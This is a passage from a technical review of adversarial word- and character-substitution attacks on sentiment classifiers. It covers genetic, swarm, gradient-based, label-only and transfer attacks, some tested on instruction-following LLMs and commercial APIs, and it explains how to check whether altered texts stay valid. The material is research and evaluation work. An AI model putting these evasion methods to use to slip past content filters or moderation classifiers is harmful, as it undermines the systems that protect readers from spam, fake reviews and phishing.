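A genetic algorithm can find pairs of replacements that a greedy search misses, because it keeps many altered texts and combines them. The attack by Alzantot and colleagues starts by changing one word in each of 60 copies of the review. For each copy, it picks a word at random, favouring words with many possible replacements, then tries four replacements and keeps the one that gives the wrong label the highest score.

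If none of the 60 texts changes the label, the program builds a new set. It keeps the best text unchanged. For each of the other 59, it picks two parents at random, favoring texts closer to the wrong label. The new text takes each word from one parent or the other, then receives one more change. In the example above, a text with "poignant" and a text with "picture" could produce one that has both. The program repeats this up to 20 times, which takes at most about 5,000 queries with these settings.

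Against an LSTM with 90% accuracy on IMDb, the genetic attack succeeded on 97% of reviews and changed 14.7% of the words. A simpler version, which kept applying the best change to a single text, succeeded on 52% and changed 19% of the words. This comparison somewhat overstates the genetic algorithm's advantage, because the simpler version also picked its words at random, while TextFooler and PWWS rank them.

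SememePSO, the attack by Zang and colleagues, uses particle swarm optimisation, a method modelled on flocks of birds. It also works with 60 altered texts, but they don't have parents. Each text keeps a record of its own best version so far, and the whole swarm shares the best version that any of them has reached. In every round, a text may copy words from its own best version and then from the shared one. Early rounds favour a text's own version, which keeps the swarm varied, and later rounds favour the shared one. After copying, a text may also receive a random replacement, with a probability of

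max(0, 1 − 2 × share of words changed)

A text with 10% of its words changed gets another replacement 80% of the time, and one with half its words changed never does.

Zang and colleagues ran all three kinds of search with the same WordNet synonyms, using PWWS as the greedy search. They used texts of at most 100 words and counted an attack as failed if it changed more than a quarter of the words. The table gives the attack success rates.

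| Search | LSTM, IMDb | LSTM, SST-2 | BERT, IMDb | BERT, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.2% | 73.3% | 73.0% | 64.6% |
| Genetic | 95.5% | 73.0% | 92.9% | 78.4% |
| Particle swarm | 98.7% | 79.2% | 96.2% | 80.9% |

The swarm search did best in every setting. The genetic search clearly beat the greedy search against BERT, but did no better than the greedy search against the LSTM on the short SST-2 sentences. Perhaps BERT's predictions depend more on combinations of words, which a greedy search handles badly.

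The next table lists early results from the four papers. The rates for TextFooler and PWWS are calculated from the accuracies before and after the attack, and a dash means the paper gives no query count.

| Attack | Classifier | Test set | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | LSTM | IMDb, up to 100 words | 97% | 14.7% | – |
| TextFooler | CNN | IMDb | 100% | 3.5% | 524 |
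| TextFooler | LSTM | IMDb | 99.7% | 5.1% | 666 |
| TextFooler | BERT | IMDb | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| TextFooler | BERT | Yelp | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |
| TextFooler | BERT | MR | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| PWWS | CNN | IMDb | 93.6% | 3.8% | – |
| PWWS | LSTM | IMDb | 97.6% | 3.4% | – |
| SememePSO | BERT | IMDb, up to 100 words | 98.7% | 3.7% | – |
| SememePSO | BERT | SST-2 | 91.2% | 8.2% | – |

The attacks use different dictionaries and limits, so the rows can't be used to rank them. The rows do show that by 2020, attacks could make the standard classifiers of the time fail on most texts. BERT resisted TextFooler only slightly better than the older networks did.

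The swarm attack needs many queries to reach its high success rate. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, ran eight earlier attacks against BERT on IMDb. PWWS succeeded on 97.4% of the reviews with an average of 1,439 queries, while the swarm attack, SememePSO, succeeded on 100% with an average of 104,624, about 73 times as many.

Query counts are hard to compare across papers. For TextFooler on IMDb, Enhos and colleagues report only 107 queries, Guo and colleagues report 733, and Jin and colleagues report 1,134. An average IMDb review has over 200 words, so scoring each word by deleting it should alone take more than 107 queries. Enhos and colleagues probably used shorter texts or counted queries differently.

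Genetic search is still in use. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) presents an attack called GAversary. It starts with up to five changes per text instead of one. To find a replacement, it hides the word and looks for words that fit the four words on either side. It ignores the hidden word's meaning, so the replacements need not be synonyms.

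An experiment on MR film-review sentences compared GAversary with two attacks that rely on single texts: BAE, which takes its replacement words from BERT, and A2T, which ranks words by gradient. The results below are for a BERT classifier, whose accuracy was 84.2% before the attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 59.8% | 29.1% | 12.0% | 18 |
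| BAE | 36.5% | 56.7% | 13.7% | 63 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 76.8% | 20.7% | 133 |

GAversary had higher success rates against a CNN (92.4%) and an LSTM (91.0%). Singh and colleagues recommend it for security tests in which finding weaknesses matters more than keeping the text natural. But they didn't compare it with TextFooler, which had already reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 11.5% in 2019 while changing fewer words (16.7%). The study is therefore weak evidence for progress in genetic search, though these results don't prove that TextFooler is better, because the BERT models and replacement rules differ.

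### Changing a single word

Many successful attacks need only one change. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) attacked BERT on MR with TextFooler and with CLARE, which can also insert words. Of the successful texts, 49% of TextFooler's and 66% of CLARE's differed from the original in one word. Since TextFooler succeeded on 72.4% of the sentences, it changed BERT's prediction on about 36% of them with one word.

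SP-Attack, their own method, looks only for such cases. It asks how many sentences each word in the classifier's vocabulary can flip:

κ(w) = share of correctly classified sentences whose label changes when w replaces one of their words

The sentences come from the training data, and w may go in any position. A direct calculation tries some 30,000 words in every position of every sentence, which took 115 hours on a graphics processor for MR. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate the effect first. They hide the word at position k, calculate the gradient g there, and approximate the result of inserting w:

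log P(with w) ≈ log P(with the word hidden) + g · (vector of w − vector of the hidden-word marker)

The program runs the classifier forwards and backwards only once per position to get the gradient. It can then score each of the 30,000 words with one quick multiplication. It checks the most promising insertions on the real classifier and stops after a long run of failures. The gradient only sets the order of the checks, so a poor estimate wastes some time but can't produce a false success.

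To attack a new sentence, the program tries each of the 50 words with the highest κ in every position. Among the versions that change the label, it picks one that scores well on computed measures of fluency and similarity to the original. The success rates on sentiment data were as follows.

| Classifier | MR | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.5% | 82.1% |
| DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT | 73.2% | 85.1% |

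The preparation requires gradients, so an outsider can't do it alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could calculate the 50 words and leak them to people without access to the model.

On MR, an average word from the vocabulary could flip the classifier's prediction on 16% of the sentences, and the strongest 0.1% of words could flip it on at least 49%. These figures measure the classifier's sensitivity rather than its error rate, because the new word doesn't have to resemble the old one. κ therefore also counts changes that should flip the label, such as replacing "superb" with "terrible". SP-Attack filters its final texts by computed similarity, but readers still have to confirm that the sentiment is unchanged.

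### Scoring the swaps in advance

TextFooler starts from nothing with every review, although the same swaps keep working. Enhos and colleagues presented an attack at the IJCNLP-AACL conference in December 2025 that learns them beforehand. It first runs a version of TextFooler on reviews that contain the 200 most frequent content words in the IMDb collection and records every swap that helped to change a label. Each swap then gets a score:

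score = C + L + F − S ± ε

- C is the drop in the classifier's confidence that the swap causes.
- L is its weight in a simple model fitted to the classifier's answers.
- F is how often the swap has succeeded, as a share of all replacements of that word.
- S is a penalty for changing the meaning.
- ε is a bonus or penalty that the attack updates from its later successes and failures.

S is described as a penalty for swaps that make the text less similar to the original. In the paper's formula, however, S is negative for those swaps, so subtracting it would favor them. The sign is worth checking before rebuilding the attack.

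The swaps go into two lists, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" can make the classifier label a positive review as negative, but replacing "brainy" with "brilliant" in a negative review rarely makes it label the review as positive. After the swaps in one list were reversed, the two lists had only about 5% of their entries in common.

An attack begins with one query to find the current label, which determines which list of swaps the program uses. The program then applies the highest-scoring swaps until the label changes or it has tried 30 of them. Finally, it undoes each swap in turn to check whether it was needed, and leaves out those that weren't. The table gives the results against BERT on IMDb. E2A is an earlier attack that learns which words to replace, but not which replacements work best.

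| Attack | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2A | 99.4% | 4.1% | 39.3 |
| Prepared on the target | 98.5% | 5.4% | 29.1 |
| The same, after 2,000 practice attacks | 99.7% | 5.4% | 27.5 |
| Prepared on a similar model | 97.7% | 5.0% | 31.2 |
| The same, after 2,000 practice attacks | 99.3% | 5.0% | 30.0 |

The averages leave out the queries used in preparation. The 2,000 practice attacks alone would have used about 56,000 queries and saved only 1.6 per review afterwards. Unless the practice served another purpose, it would take some 35,000 reviews to make up for those queries. An outsider who wants to stay unnoticed would realistically use the version prepared on a similar model without practice, which still needs only 31 queries per review on average.

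The target classifier may have been easy to fool, because Enhos and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 reviews. They also found that the best swaps differ between BERT and older networks, so a list made for one kind of classifier is less useful against another. Applying the same list in reverse can help defend a classifier.

### Working with labels alone

Deletion scores are useless if the classifier returns only a label. Removing one word from a clearly positive review nearly always leaves the label at "positive", so every word looks equally unimportant.

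Attacks on such classifiers usually start instead by replacing random words with synonyms until the label changes, which can take many replacements. They then put back as many original words as they can without losing the new label, and look for better replacements in the positions that are still changed. Guo and colleagues point out that most of these attacks search for these replacements greedily. Once such an attack has chosen a word for one position, it doesn't return to that position, so it can miss good combinations, as in the example with "poignant" and "picture".

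Their attack, LBA, appeared in July 2026 and draws samples instead. In each round it picks one of the changed positions at random and puts in a random synonym. It then rates the new text before spending a query on it:

π(x') = A(x') × Q(x')

A is high if changes at this position have often appeared in texts that fooled the classifier. Q is a weighted sum of four computed measures. Having few changed words counts for half, similarity to the original for a quarter, and grammar and fluency for the rest. The better the new text compares with the current one, the more likely LBA is to accept it and send it to the classifier. LBA sometimes accepts a worse text, and it can return to any changed position, so an early choice doesn't rule out later ones.

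Guo and colleagues gave each attack a fixed number of queries against BERT. The results for the smallest query budgets include TextFooler, which had access to BERT's scores. Of the label-only attacks, Texthoaxer came closest to LBA in the share of words changed.

| Test set | Queries allowed | TextFooler: success | TextFooler: words changed | Label-only attacks: success | Texthoaxer: words changed | LBA: words changed |
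|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 13.7% | 11.4% | 90.7% | 21.6% | 14.0% |
| Yelp | 200 | 32.2% | 7.7% | 97.1% | 17.2% | 8.2% |
| IMDb | 400 | 40.3% | 3.1% | 87.3% | 14.1% | 4.2% |

All the label-only attacks have the same success rate because they use the same random start, and a text counts as a success as soon as that start changes the label. But LBA needs far fewer changes than the other attacks, less than a third as many as Texthoaxer on IMDb.

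The label-only attacks have less information than TextFooler but succeed more often, because they change many words before their first query has to succeed. TextFooler uses much of a small query budget to rank the words, then changes them one at a time. It changed the smallest share of words, partly because it succeeded only on the easier texts.

LBA also worked against language models that follow instructions. The table gives rounded results with 50 queries for MR and 200 for Yelp.

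| Model | MR: success | MR: words changed | Yelp: success | Yelp: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 97% | 11% | 75% | 10% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 90% | 15% | 63% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 20% | 51% | 22% |

GPT-4o was the hardest to fool and required the most changes. The model name in the paper suggests a "mini" version, so the full GPT-4o might have done better. Changing a fifth of the words also makes it less certain that the classifier was wrong, because the changes may have altered the text's sentiment.

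### Preparing the attack on other models

SEP-Attack, the 2026 attack by Liu and colleagues, prepares its texts on four classifiers other than the target, such as ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a CNN when the target is BERT. It combines their answers into one score:

δ = Σ weight × (probability of the correct label − probability of the strongest wrong label)

A low or negative δ means that the four models together are close to making a mistake or have already made one. Nobody knows beforehand which model most resembles the target, so the attack uses four sets of weights, chosen to differ as much as possible.

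For each set of weights, the program ranks the words by the effect of deleting them and replaces them with the synonyms that lower δ most. It lets the text move 0.20 from the original, past the limit of 0.15, and then undoes the replacements that matter least. This corrects some errors in the deletion scores, because the program can still restore a word that seemed important at first. Ten rounds with four sets of weights give 40 altered texts. The program sends the ten most promising to the target, and the attack succeeds if any of them changes the label.

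Liu and colleagues compared SEP-Attack with an older method, Ensemble, which runs TextFooler on a group of models and submits the results. Each method had ten queries to the target.

| Target | Test set | Ensemble | SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MR | 19.1% | 70.2% |
| BERT | Yelp | 27.5% | 93.0% |
| BERT | IMDb | 37.4% | 99.1% |
| LSTM | MR | 26.2% | 78.5% |
| LSTM | Yelp | 30.0% | 93.6% |
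| LSTM | IMDb | 46.5% | 99.5% |
| CNN | MR | 22.2% | 75.9% |
| CNN | Yelp | 27.0% | 82.9% |
| CNN | IMDb | 53.0% | 98.8% |

The attack does better on longer texts, probably because they offer more words to change within the same relative limit.

To choose the ten texts, the program changes a few more words in each of the 40 and favors those whose δ stays low. The assumption is that a text that only narrowly fools the four models is less likely to fool a fifth. This step makes little difference in practice. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of extra changes from none to 30% of the text's length, the success rate against BERT on Yelp stayed between 92.7% and 93.0%.

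The near-perfect rates also depend on how much the attacker's models have in common with the target. In these tests, all five classifiers were built for the same collections of reviews. SEP-Attack did worse against the Google and Alibaba services (75.3% and 64.1%), whose training data the attacker doesn't know. It still beat Ensemble (16.5% and 18.6%) and HQA-Attack, a label-only method with 100 queries (37.1% and 55.4%).

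## Checking that the sentence is still fluent and means the same

Many attacks check an altered text with a single similarity score, but the text has to meet four separate requirements if readers are to understand it the same way as the original. Each of these published replacements fails a different requirement.

| Requirement | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | A grating, emaciated flick | A grates, lanky flick |
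| Naturalness | Great character interaction | Gargantuan character interaction |
| Meaning | implicit relation discovery | explicit relation discovery |
| Sentiment | a story powerful enough | a story pompous enough |

The "meaning" example comes from *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which studies attacks on language models that review research papers. The other examples come from TextFooler's output and appear in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020).

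Only the last replacement changes the correct sentiment label. "A grates, lanky flick" is ungrammatical, but nobody would read it as positive. "Explicit relation discovery" is fluent but means something else. A text that keeps its whole meaning normally keeps its sentiment too, but a text can also keep its sentiment when its meaning changes, as in the swap of "pie" for "ham". A tester therefore has to measure sentiment separately.

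### Grammar checkers

LanguageTool combines thousands of hand-written rules with statistics on unusual word sequences. It catches some errors that are common in altered texts but rare in human writing. In 3,115 altered texts, Morris and colleagues counted 294 cases of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates", compared with 20 in the originals.

The check should count only errors the attack adds, because real reviews already contain many. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, the unaltered film reviews averaged 10.8 errors each. Most attacks raised this average to between 11.0 and 11.7, but BAE raised it to 15.0 and left 92.4% of the reviews with more errors than before.

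LanguageTool also misses many errors, as Chiang and Lee found with wrong verb forms. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) compared it with human readers, who said that the attack had added errors to 40.6% of the altered texts. LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%. Some readers may have counted an odd word as a grammar error, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

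In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers seem to have suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found grammatical. Dyrmishi and colleagues report the reverse, which would make grammar a poor guide to naturalness, but they appear to have mixed up the answers. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors.

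### Perplexity

The usual automatic measure of naturalness is perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a language model. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. The probabilities in these three-word examples are invented.

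| Text | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly dreadful acting | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 46 |
| Truly direful acting | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 464 |
| Truly superb acting | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 46 |

For the first text, the product is 0.00001, and raising it to the power of −1/3 gives a perplexity of 46. "Direful" is a thousand times less likely than "dreadful", so using it raises the perplexity by a factor of 10, the cube root of 1,000. But replacing "dreadful" with "superb" reverses the judgement without changing the perplexity.

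Perplexity is also nearly useless for spotting one odd word in a long text. In a 200-word review, the same switch to "direful" would raise it by only 3.5%, because the 200th root of 1,000 is 1.035. Morris (2020) avoids this problem in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* by checking each replacement separately. The attack rejects a word if its log probability is more than 2 below that of the original word. With natural logarithms, the new word must be at least about a seventh as likely as the old one, so "direful" would fail. Some good replacements would also fail, because words like "wondrous" are rare even when they fit.

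### Sentence similarity

Most attacks check meaning by turning the original and altered texts into vectors and using the cosine of the angle between them as a similarity score. Chiang and Lee found that this score barely distinguishes antonyms from synonyms. In an extreme case given by Morris, a review says that a film "may please those who love movies that blare with pop songs", but that young science fiction fans will hate it. Replacing "please" with "displease", "love" with "hate" and "young" with "old" still gives a similarity of 0.92, which is above TextFooler's minimum of 0.878 (converted to the same scale).

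Morris calls such texts second-order examples because the similarity model makes the mistake, not the classifier. He searched for them by replacing at least three words with antonyms. At any threshold, ordinary attacks on classifiers succeeded more than twice as often as this search, and Morris infers that most published successes may be genuine classifier errors.

That inference is weak because the search needed three words with fitting antonyms, while a single change from "good" to "bad" can reverse a review. The comparison also counts every ordinary success that passed the similarity check as genuine, even though the check's reliability was what was in question.

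TextFooler's check also has a loophole, because it compares each new version of the sentence with the previous one instead of the original (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021, *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*). A minimum similarity of 0.878 allows an angle of about 29° per step, so two steps in the same direction could reach 57°, a similarity of only 0.54.

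When Hauser and colleagues made TextFooler compare every altered version with the original text, at the same similarity threshold, its success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news reports and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews. A good part of its published success had therefore depended on versions that had drifted too far from the original.

### Other models as judges

To check that the sentiment is unchanged, a tester can run a second classifier and keep only the texts to which it still gives the original label. But if the second classifier makes the same errors as the first, this check discards the best examples, which fool both classifiers without changing the sentiment. For instance, if both label a positive review with substituted words as negative, the tester wrongly concludes that its sentiment has changed.

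Classifiers often share errors, which is why attacks prepared on one model can work on another. In *IAE*, a Chinese study (Yi and Huang, 2024), texts prepared on a small CNN reduced an LSTM's accuracy on negative Amazon reviews from 93.6% to 32.2%, while texts prepared on BERT reduced it only to 88.6%. The choice of a second classifier to check the texts therefore matters. A second classifier can also miss a real change in sentiment if it gives little weight to the replaced word.

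A large language model can answer more specific questions, such as whether two texts mean the same. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for this and compared its answers with those of two people on 150 examples. Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce) was 0.680 and 0.639 between the model and each person, and 0.634 between the two people. The model was therefore about as good as a second person. But the paper's attacks were meant to make language models invent facts, and a review whose tone depends on one word may be harder to judge.

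Some models fail much simpler tests. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) had models rate answers to questions, then swapped in questions that the answers didn't fit. GPT-4.1-nano's average rating fell from 65.5 to 26.4, as it should, but Mistral 7B's fell only from 62.5 to 57.7. *YESciEval* (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama gave overly generous scores to text with deliberately broken syntax. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and current ones probably do better. Tests like these are easy enough to run on any judge before relying on it.

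### What human raters found

In the first papers on these attacks, Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as preserving meaning, grammar and the labels people give the text, and Alzantot and colleagues reported that people classified their altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, the TextFooler paper used two human raters and the Alzantot paper used 20.

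Morris and colleagues repeated the exercise with more raters and a stricter question. For each combination of attack and test set, they took 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier and collected ten ratings of each from Mechanical Turk workers. The workers saw both versions with the differences highlighted and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 means "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70.

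The question leaves out the word "similar" because two texts that share nearly all their words look similar even if they contradict each other. Asking about similarity therefore inflates the scores.

In attacks on BERT, Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until raters agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum between the original and altered sentences to 0.98, and rejected substitutions that introduced new errors detected by LanguageTool.

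| Test set | Success rate before | Success rate after | Meaning score before | Meaning score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

Most of the earlier success came from loose word choice. Removing the limit on which words could be substituted raised the success rate on IMDb back to 87.1%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 15.0%. A more thorough search didn't help much either. Under the strict limits, a genetic search succeeded on 12.0% of the MR sentences using 4,432 queries per sentence, while the greedy search succeeded on 10.6% using 27.

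Success rates under the tighter limits don't show how many of the original successes were valid. A limit based on average ratings discards good replacements that score low and admits bad ones that score high, especially other forms of the same word. One text that passed the strict limits changes "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", which makes BERT classify the text as positive.

Hauser and colleagues estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning. For each attack method, they showed people 100 single replacements, each within a short window of text. Five people rated each replacement from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree". The average rating was above 5 for 24% of replacements from TextFooler, 13% from PWWS, 7% from BERT-Attack (which takes its words from BERT) and 3% from BAE.

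An altered text usually contains several replacements, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if all of them are. Let q be the share of valid replacements and p(i) the share of texts with i replacements. Then

share of valid texts = p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

If a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid (q = 0.24), a text with two has a 5.8% chance and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Over all texts, the chance of being valid is then about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

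The formula assumes that whether one replacement in a text is good doesn't depend on the others. If good replacements cluster in certain texts, more texts are valid than the formula predicts. If every text had only good or only bad replacements, and all texts had the same number of them, 24% of TextFooler's texts would be valid. Hauser and colleagues expect the true share to be lower than their estimate, partly because readers are less forgiving of a sentence with several changes.

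The estimate also concerns meaning, but substitutions preserve sentiment much more often. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* measured this for four automatic attacks and 43 people on the same 170 film reviews. The people could see how the classifier responded to each change. They changed its label in 86% of cases when they could ignore meaning, and in 49% when they were told to preserve meaning and grammar.

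Other people then rated how positive or negative each text was, from 1 to 5, with three or four ratings per text. The last column below is the product of the other two.

| Attacker | Label changed | Of these, sentiment kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

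The shares in the last two columns are probably somewhat too high because the analysis left out texts with an average rating of exactly 3, the midpoint of the scale. The human attackers probably did poorly because many of them kept changing opinion words until the classifier's prediction changed, and by then readers also judged the sentiment differently.

Readers can still recognize the sentiment of a long review after quite a bad replacement. In the review where a person had changed "dullest" to "simplest", TextFooler chose "neatest", and the classifier switched to positive. Readers gave TextFooler's version a sentiment score of 1.0, the lowest possible, compared with 1.9 for the original.

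Dyrmishi and colleagues used shorter texts, of at most 50 words, and many more participants (378). The next table comes from the part of their questionnaire that showed participants altered and unaltered reviews one at a time, in random order, and never two versions of the same review. A later part showed both versions together. All nine attacks had fooled DistilBERT.

| Texts | Readers recognised the original sentiment | Readers suspected a computer |
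|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |

The readers were not significantly less accurate on texts altered by TextFooler, the genetic attacks IGA and FGA, or the greedy attack Kuleshov than on unaltered texts. Their accuracy was close to chance for BAE and CLARE, probably because both take their replacements from a masked language model.

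Overall, readers gave 28.1% of the altered texts the wrong label, but they also mislabeled 11.2% of the originals, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points. The suspicion figures also need to be adjusted down, because the questionnaire told participants at the start that a program might have replaced some words, so they were looking for signs of it. Someone skimming reviews before booking a hotel is less likely to notice.

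About 4%, 86% or 93% of TextFooler's successful attacks are acceptable, depending on the study. The lowest figure counts only attacks in which every replacement preserves the original word's meaning, while the other two count any attack in which the whole text keeps its sentiment. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a sentiment classifier, but they come from full reviews or short paragraphs. In a single sentence with one opinion word, a poor replacement is much more likely to change the sentiment.

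### Whether invalid successes matter

When TextFooler changes "powerful" to "pompous" and BERT's prediction becomes "negative", that prediction is correct for the new sentence. Hauser and colleagues conclude from such cases that BERT is a lot more robust than the attack papers suggest. They would prefer a success rate of 10–20% with valid examples and a good analysis to one of 80–90% with nonsensical words. The high rates are also a misleading guide to fixing the classifier, because training it to ignore the difference between "powerful" and "pompous" would make it worse.

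Attacks that pass these checks still reveal faults in the classifier. Readers don't take "Skip the films" as praise, and a classifier that does has learned something wrong about the word "film". Even under the strict limits of Morris and colleagues, which excluded many replacements that readers would have accepted, BERT failed on between 5% and 14% of texts. Misclassifying an awkward text is also a fault if readers agree on its sentiment, because non-native speakers often write awkward reviews and a classifier should classify them correctly.

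Researchers also disagree about whether an attack has to go unnoticed. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) question this requirement in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*. Morris and colleagues mention people who download pirated documents and don't mind alterations made to get past a filter. Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that fake news or a phishing email still has to convince a reader after passing the filter, so clumsy wording ruins it. They accept clumsy wording only where no people are involved.

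*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) doubts that ordinary spammers would use word substitution, because they would need to know the model or query it freely. This objection is somewhat weaker now that attackers can prepare their texts on other models and submit only a few to the target model.

The requirements depend on who reads the text. A fake review has to sound natural to customers, but a flood of posts meant to distort an automatic count of opinions doesn't, because hardly anyone will read them one by one. The sentiment has to stay the same in both cases, because an attacker who doesn't care how people understand the text can simply write the opposite opinion instead of substituting words.

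### Irony

A polarity filter would reject a text in which "terrible" becomes "talented", but Yi and Huang make such changes deliberately. One of their original sentences, translated from Chinese, is "He is a really terrible goalkeeper, allowing the other side to score six goals." With "talented" in place of "terrible", the sentence is positive if taken literally, but the six goals make it obvious that the writer is mocking him.

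The program finds a noun and the adjective that expresses an opinion of it. It then searches a table of about 114,000 noun–adjective pairs for positive adjectives that commonly go with that noun, and picks the one that makes the most likely sentence. The table prevents mistakes such as replacing "disgusting" with "delicious" in a description of a man, where "elegant" would fit. Finally, the program adds a sentence of mock praise, such as "It is really praiseworthy", so the attack does more than substitute words.

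On 500 negative reviews from Meituan, a Chinese delivery service, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 37.0%. On 500 negative Amazon reviews, it fell from 94.4% to 53.8% in the most damaging version. Four Chinese-speaking students judged both ironic and unaltered reviews. They recognised the intended sentiment in 86 of 100 ironic Meituan reviews and 84 of 100 ironic Amazon reviews, compared with 91 and 90 for unaltered reviews. They rated the ironic reviews as less fluent, giving them 3.50 out of 5 for Meituan and 3.75 for Amazon, compared with 4.25 and 4.50 for the unaltered ones.

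Only four students rated the texts, and they rated only those that had fooled a classifier. Irony also needs a fact that contradicts the praise. In "The food is really unpalatable, and it's better to go to another restaurant", changing "unpalatable" to "delicious" doesn't produce irony, because nothing in the sentence shows what was wrong with the food. Yi and Huang attributed 38% of a sample of failures to such weak links between the praise and its context.

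Irony is a reason for testers not to use a polarity filter to determine what readers would understand. The filter is sensible for building a replacement dictionary, but here it would discard most of the valid examples. Only people, or a judge that understands the context as well as they do, can distinguish the goalkeeper example from the restaurant example.

### A rating protocol

The studies above suggest a procedure that a small team can carry out in a few days.

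1. Draw 100 successful texts at random for each attack and test set, and mix them with 100 unaltered texts from other reviews. Add a few obvious reversals, such as "good" changed to "bad", and exclude raters who miss them. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning.
2. Show each text on its own to at least five people who haven't seen the original. A rater who knows the original can read its meaning into a garbled version.
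3. Ask how positive or negative the text is, from 1 to 5, and allow "can't tell" as an answer. A change from "great" to "decent" may move the rating from 5 to 4, which a choice between two labels would hide.
4. Ask separately how natural the text sounds, as *Q-FAKER* (2025) did with its four raters. Don't mention altered texts until the end, because people who expect them will look for them.
5. Have a second group compare the two versions, with the changes marked, and say whether the meaning is the same and whether the changes add grammar errors.
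6. Decide before collecting any answers what counts as valid. For example, most raters must choose the original side of the sentiment scale, and the text must sound at least as natural as the weakest tenth of the unaltered ones.
7. Report the attack success rate before and after removing the invalid texts.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack changes 720 of those labels, a success rate of 80%. If people rate 100 of the 720 altered reviews and find that 70 keep their sentiment, the success rate after removing the others is 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%. If only 40 of those 70 also sound natural, the rate for an attacker who has to convince readers is 0.80 × 0.40 = 32%.

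With a sample of 100, the 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the 56% could be anywhere from 49% to 63%. The raters' judgments of the unaltered texts show how much of the drop is due to rater error. If they misjudge 10 of the 100 unaltered texts, some of the 30 altered texts they rejected were probably fine.

The corrected rate can still be too low, because an attack stops at the first text that changes the label. If readers reject that text, a longer search might still find a valid one. To measure the classifier's robustness, a tester should restart the search for each review whose altered text was rejected, with the rejected replacements removed from the dictionary.

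## How character-level attacks compare

Readers reject many texts from word substitution attacks because the new word means something else. A character-level attack avoids this by keeping the word and altering its letters. In Roth and colleagues' example, "The movie was absolutely fantastic", a character-level attack changes "fantastic" to "f4ntastic", while a word substitution attack might change "movie" to "film".

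### What the classifier receives

Older neural networks have a fixed vocabulary, and any word outside it gets the vector of a special "unknown" entry. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that exploits this. There are 26⁷, or about 8 billion, possible strings of seven letters, but a vocabulary often has no more than 50,000 words. Almost any typo therefore turns a word into "unknown", and the classifier loses the opinion the word expressed.

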